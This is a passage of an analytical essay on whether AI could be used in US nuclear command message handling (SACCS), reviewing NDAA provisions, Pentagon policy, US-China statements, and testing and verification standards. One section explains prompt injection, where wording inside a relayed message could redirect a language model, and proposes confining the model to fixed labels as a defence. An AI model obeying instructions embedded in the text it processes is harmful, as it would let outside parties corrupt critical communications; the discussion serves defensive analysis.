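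The section is also weak as law. Its official title begins "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally uses for nonbinding opinions, and its key verb is "should". It sets no test for AI tools to pass and no penalty. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, and says it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep final authority over the use of nuclear weapons. Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the section, so it has reason to stress its importance. But its reading fits the text, which treats AI in communications as something to use carefully.

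The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 appears to have added little on AI in nuclear command. The act has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' overview of the act's nuclear provisions lists none on AI in nuclear command, but it may have left out a minor one.

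### The bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress is considering a firmer rule. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023.

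The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. SACCS carries new targets for missiles, so under the committee's text, AI could help pick a target and the network could send it to a launch center, as long as a person made the decision to launch.

Most of the committee's language follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that also aims to expand the military's use of AI. According to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), the bill would sort autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into two tiers of risk, with more human oversight for the higher tier. The Pentagon's research chief would have to review them before development and again before use. The reviews would cover safe design,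 cybersecurity and the law of war.

An AI tool for nuclear messages would fall outside the launch ban but could come under these reviews, which cover AI capabilities as well as weapons. The reviews may therefore matter more than the ban for message handling. Their value would depend on who does the testing, and the committee would give much of that work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose proposed budget for the year is down by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

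The draft would also create a record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in AI and autonomous systems. Before June 1980, nobody kept records of the false data that NORAD's computers produced two or three times a year, so investigators had no history to consult. A shared record could help the Air Force avoid that problem with AI.

None of this was law by mid-October 2026. A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed 50 to 46 on July 14, the technology news site MeriTalk reported. Democrats who objected to the bill's size and to the president's military actions in Iran voted against starting debate. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee.

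### Pentagon policy

The Department of Defense's broadest promise, from its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a person "in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A 2023 news story, reposted by the website techyes, quotes the promise.

The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and reports before the decision, and "executing" extends it to orders afterward. The promise also covers ending the use of nuclear weapons, so an order to stop has the same protection as an order to fire. On its face, this is the only one of these rules that covers the whole path of a message.

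The department most likely meant that people must make the judgments. An officer writes the order, and another officer at the receiving end decides whether it is genuine. The promise can't mean that a person must handle every step, because when the department made it, SACCS relays had already been passing orders from one computer to the next for decades with no officer approving each transfer. Much depends on which actions count as "critical". Moving a text from Offutt to Dyess might not count, but deciding that a message repeats an earlier one and hiding it from the crew probably should. REACT consoles have done that with conventional software since the 1990s.

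The 2022 promise is also policy and not law, so a later administration can change it without asking Congress.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the general policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive probably does not apply to a message relay, since a computer that carries text is not a weapon system in the usual sense.

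### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China, meeting in Peru, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only that decision, set up no inspections, and left each country to define "control".

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed similar issues in Shenzhen in November 2026. The main American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who used "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both presidents wanted people to "always be involved" when SI makes a military decision, and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

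This is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war, but its wording is weaker. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for example by approving whatever a computer recommends. Bessent's quoted remarks do not mention nuclear weapons, although launching one would be a major military action.

It is unclear how firm the understanding is. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

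### How far "human control" reaches

Message handling comes both before and after a president's decision, and the rules cover the two stages unevenly.

| Rule or statement | Standing | Reports before the decision | The decision to launch | Orders after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy of the administration at the time | Human in the loop for critical actions | Human in the loop | Human in the loop for critical actions |
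| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Enacted, but advisory | Not named in the central sentence | The president's, by assumption | AI should not compromise validation or the need for human action |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal year 2027 | Not law by mid-October 2026 | Possible review of AI tools | AI prohibited | Possible review of AI tools |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Political statement | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
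| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Known mainly from Bessent's account | Covered only if AI makes a "military decision" | Human involvement | Covered only if AI makes a "military decision" |

Critics think the focus on the launch decision misses the likelier danger. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* concentrates on "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or preemptive strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they are launched. If AI predicts an enemy launch and commanders strike first, the crisis escalates before anyone reaches the nuclear launch decision that the rules protect. The article draws on contracts, government documents and commanders' statements, but much of it forecasts how the military may use these tools.

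The same objection applies to messages. A president who reads an AI summary of force status reports still makes the decision, but the AI chooses what goes into the summary. With fixed-rule programs, a programmer decided which totals to show, but officers could at least find out what the rule was.

Supporters reply that banning AI throughout nuclear communications would give up benefits. People under time pressure misread reports, and in the older launch centers an overloaded crew sorted printouts by hand. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) revisits a 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks, which leaves room to accept some uses and refuse others. Agahi similarly holds that AI should support human judgment and never replace it.

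The critics are right that the rules have a gap, but as supporters point out, requiring a person at every step can't be the answer. The network has not worked that way since the 1960s. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". For message handling, that could mean a list of the steps AI may not perform alone, starting with discarding an EAM, changing its text or declaring it genuine. The US rules and US-China statements in the table contain no such list, so the Air Force would have to settle most of these questions when deciding whether to certify a particular tool.

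## Could an AI component meet the standards these computers had to meet?

SACCS relays had to deliver each message exactly and keep a record of it. The network had to deliver an EAM end to end within 15 seconds, and its security code had to pass formal verification and human review. Whether a learned system could do the same depends on the job and the kind of system. A small neural network with a few numeric inputs is much easier to check than a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which reads text and writes its answer one fragment at a time.

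### Exact delivery

A conventional relay copies a message by moving its characters, whereas a language model predicts each next fragment, and some predictions are wrong. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to repeat strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but often failed on long runs of the same letter, stopping too early or running on too long. One of them, Qwen3.5, returned nothing 112 times. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with strings of two symbols and with lists of measurements. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50 percent.

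This probably happens because a model keeps its place by matching the last few characters it has written to the same characters in the original, then copying whatever follows. In a repetitive text, those characters occur in many places. A coded order looks much like random letters, so a model might copy it well, but a status report with rows of identical entries would be harder to copy.

Even very rare errors add up over a long message. If a model gets one character in a million wrong, and the errors are independent, about one in 245 full-length SACCS messages (4,080 characters) will contain a mistake. Real models can have much higher error rates. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on copying long decimal numbers into computer code. Of the 2,200 attempts with 100 numbers, 909 were perfect, but none of the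 4,400 attempts with 300 or 500 numbers were. Several of these models were small or old, and output length limits may explain some of the failures.

Newer designs may fix the problem. Guo and colleagues trained a small model with a different way of tracking position, and it correctly copied every test string of about 2,000 characters. Even perfect copying would only match what an ordinary copy instruction already does. Haque and colleagues recommend leaving exact output to conventional programs and checking it with a checksum, a short number computed from the text that almost always changes if the text does. A relay built that way could meet the standard, but the conventional program would do the copying instead of the AI.

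### The record, and getting the same answer twice

A conventional program could easily keep a journal by saving everything the model read and wrote, along with the model's version. Using the journal to explain a mistake would be harder. The old network followed fixed rules, but a language model may answer the same input differently the second time, even under settings meant to prevent this (*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, 2026).

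One reason is that servers process several requests together, which can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation hardly matters when a model gives a fragment a probability near 0 or 1, but matters a good deal when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. A message's label might therefore change between runs if the message is ambiguous, though probably not if it is clear-cut. Investigators are more likely to need to replay the ambiguous messages.

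Engineers can remove this variation with software that makes every run identical, with some loss of performance. The Air Force could accept that loss on a private network with its own hardware. Engineers could then reproduce a model's mistake exactly, but they still might not know why the model made it.

### The time limit

A small neural network usually does the same number of calculations for every input, so engineers can work out its longest running time in advance. A language model takes longer the more it writes. If it produced 100 four-character fragments a second, it would take about ten seconds to rewrite the longest SACCS message. Sending that message over two lines at the network's normal speed already took nearly 14 of the 15 seconds allowed.

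A one-word label would take much less time, unless the model reasoned at length first. The safest arrangement is for the relay to forward the message without waiting for the AI.

### Reviewed and verified code

A neural network has no source code of the kind that the SACCS security officer had to review. Its behavior depends on parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and retraining can change all of them at once. SACCS needed a complete new certification whenever the U.S. Air Force added a trusted process. Adding an AI component as a trusted process would therefore have required a new certification, and each retraining probably would have required another.

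Researchers can prove some facts about a neural network directly, typically that every input within a certain range produces an acceptable output. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verification programs did on such problems. These were the sizes of some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | What the proofs covered |
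|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to an image, in some cases to a single pixel |
| Vision transformers, related in design to language models | 68,000–76,000 | Very slight changes to an image |
| Text classifier | About 4,000 | Groups of similar sentences |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft positions and movements |

This is far from verifying a language model. For the text classifier, a separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proofs do not cover that conversion. One of the open models in the copying test by Haque and colleagues has 120 billion parameters, about 870 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

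Besides size, the number of possible inputs makes verification difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof about all inputs is practical only if they have a structure that can be described compactly in mathematics. Otherwise, a verifier that can only observe the model's answers may have to try every possible text. There are about 10³¹ possible messages of just 20 letters and digits.

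The collision-avoidance networks are a better comparison for SACCS. They take five numbers as input, and the competition tested them against ten properties. A network that chose between communication lines using a few measurements, such as delay and error rate, might be small enough for similar proofs. The Air Force would still have to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or not properly supported. The winner gave one such answer.

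### How much testing would be enough?

Where proof is impossible, the Air Force would have to rely on tests. Two calculations show how demanding these would be.

Assume that an AI system sorts 1,000 messages a day, gets one in 100,000 wrong, and makes its errors independently. It would make about one error every 100 days. The SACCS squadron processes 84 million Strategic Command messages a year, and at that volume the same system would make about 840 errors a year. Most might only put a routine report in the wrong queue, but an error that hid an EAM from a crew would be far more serious, so a single average error rate is a poor measure of safety.

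The second calculation is about proving that errors are rare. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers need enough trials that a system with exactly that rate would pass less than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ < 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 million

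All three million trials must be error-free. If testers allow one error, they need about 4.7 million trials. Guo and colleagues ran 50 trials for each length and type of string, so even a perfect score could not rule out an error rate of nearly 6 percent.

At 1,000 messages a day, three million trials would take more than eight years. A computer could run through stored messages much faster, but somebody would have to collect three million realistic ones. Under the 1997 rules, SACCS relays kept their journals for only 10 or 30 days. Thousands of slightly altered copies of one message would not be independent trials, because a flaw that affects one copy probably affects them all. A new version of the model would also need new tests.

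### Why a crisis weakens the tests

The calculation assumes that the test messages resemble the ones the system will handle in use. Most SACCS messages are sent in peacetime. In a crisis, a relay might receive far more messages, garbled text from damaged lines, nothing from some sites, and new orders that closely resemble earlier ones. It might also receive false data like the false data NORAD's computers sent in June 1980.

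If one test message in 100,000 came from a real crisis, three million trials would include about 30 such messages. Even if the system handled all 30 correctly, testers could not rule out an error rate of nearly 10 percent in a crisis. If all the test messages came from peacetime, the trials would give no statistical assurance about how the system would perform in a crisis.

Errors in a crisis may also come in clusters. If a model misreads one unusual format, it may misread every message in that format during the same crisis, at every site that uses the model. Exercises can supply some of the missing examples, but their writers have to guess what a real crisis would look like.

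Conventional software can fail in a crisis too, but people can inspect its rules beforehand.

### Messages that contain instructions

A SACCS relay used a message's header to decide what to do with it and passed the rest along as text. A language model receives both its instructions and the message as text, and does not reliably distinguish between them. Wording in a message can therefore change what the model does, whether someone intended that or an innocent sentence happens to read like a command. Security specialists call this problem prompt injection.

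This would matter most for free text from outside the network, such as intelligence reports. Encryption doesn't help, because it protects a message in transit but doesn't change what it contains. Developers can train models to resist such text, but training does not guarantee they always will.

A safer approach is to limit what a misled model can do. A small conventional program could accept only a few fixed labels from the model. If the model also had no power to send, change or delete a message, hostile text could at worst produce a wrong label, which could still mislead an officer who trusted it.

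### If AI only advises

Supporters of AI can reply that nobody needs to put a model in the path of an order. Simple software could deliver the original message while the AI worked on a copy, perhaps marking a garbled character or pointing out an unusual pattern. The old standards would then apply to the simple software, which could meet them. This is a good answer on exact delivery and the time limit, but it doesn't address how officers would treat the AI's advice.

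People also make mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Advice from AI can reduce errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, cutting mistakes by more than two-thirds. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it.

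Studies disagree about how strong this tendency is:

- **Data labeling.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI.
- **Fact-checking.** Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, but also made less effort themselves when the AI was confident.
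- **West Point cadets.** Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's.
- **Israeli military personnel.** Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a study with 2,015 participants, who used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the distrust.

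The two military studies suggest that officers would not simply approve whatever a computer recommended. But the cadets were volunteers who took a median of 12 minutes to answer a survey. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote that study, told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Both studies also dealt with targets rather than messages.

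Earlier research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite found that people over-relied on automation more when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A message-checking tool good enough for nuclear command would be right almost every time, perhaps for years. Its users would get little practice catching its mistakes, and the first serious one might come in a crisis. Drills with deliberate errors could help, as long as crews could never confuse drill messages with real ones.

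### AI that writes the code

AI could also help write or translate the network's software without running on the network. A separate program would check a mathematical proof that the new code does what its specification requires.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most projects. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. Its main proofs run to about 165,000 lines, or 19 for every line of code, and adding one feature later took about a person-year of further proof work. Language models are now good at writing proofs, and the checker rejects any proof that is wrong, so nobody has to trust the models. AI can also help build verifiers. In the neural network competition, a verifier that two researchers created in two months with an AI coding tool came second, and it was not among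 the programs with incorrect answers.

A proof checker cannot verify that the specification itself is right. If a specification requires a relay to save each message before acknowledging it, but leaves out what happens to saved messages after a restart, the code could satisfy it and still lose an order. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the work of writing specifications as a main limit on verified software. For SACCS, engineers would have to recover the full set of rules from old code, manuals and the memories of the people who maintain it.

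Donaldson is also working on verified software for running language models. Verification would show that the computer calculates the model's output correctly, but not that the output is a correct reading of a message.

### Which tasks could pass

| Task | Could it meet the standards? | Main evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Searching maintenance records | Yes, if technicians check the original documents | How often they notice a wrong answer |
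| Writing or translating relay software | Yes, with checked proofs and a sound specification | A complete specification of the old network's behavior |
| Choosing routes for routine messages | Possibly, with a small network and a conventional fallback | Proofs and tests based on real line failures |
| Flagging intrusions or unusual messages | Possibly, as an extra alarm that cannot block traffic | Rates of false alarms and missed cases |
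| Summarizing reports for commanders | Not the standard of exactness; only as an aid beside the originals | Error rates on crisis-like reports |
| Relaying the text of an EAM | No for a language model, and ordinary software already does it | A reason to use AI at all |
| Discarding an EAM as a repeat, or declaring one genuine | No, with present methods of proof and testing | Proof over all possible messages, or valid tests for a crisis |

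The Air Force could collect some of this evidence without risking a real message. It could run an AI tool on copies of SACCS traffic, keep the tool's output away from crews, and compare that output with the answers of conventional software and trained officers. To judge the results, it would need to know how often the existing software and crews make mistakes, and there appear to be no public figures for either.
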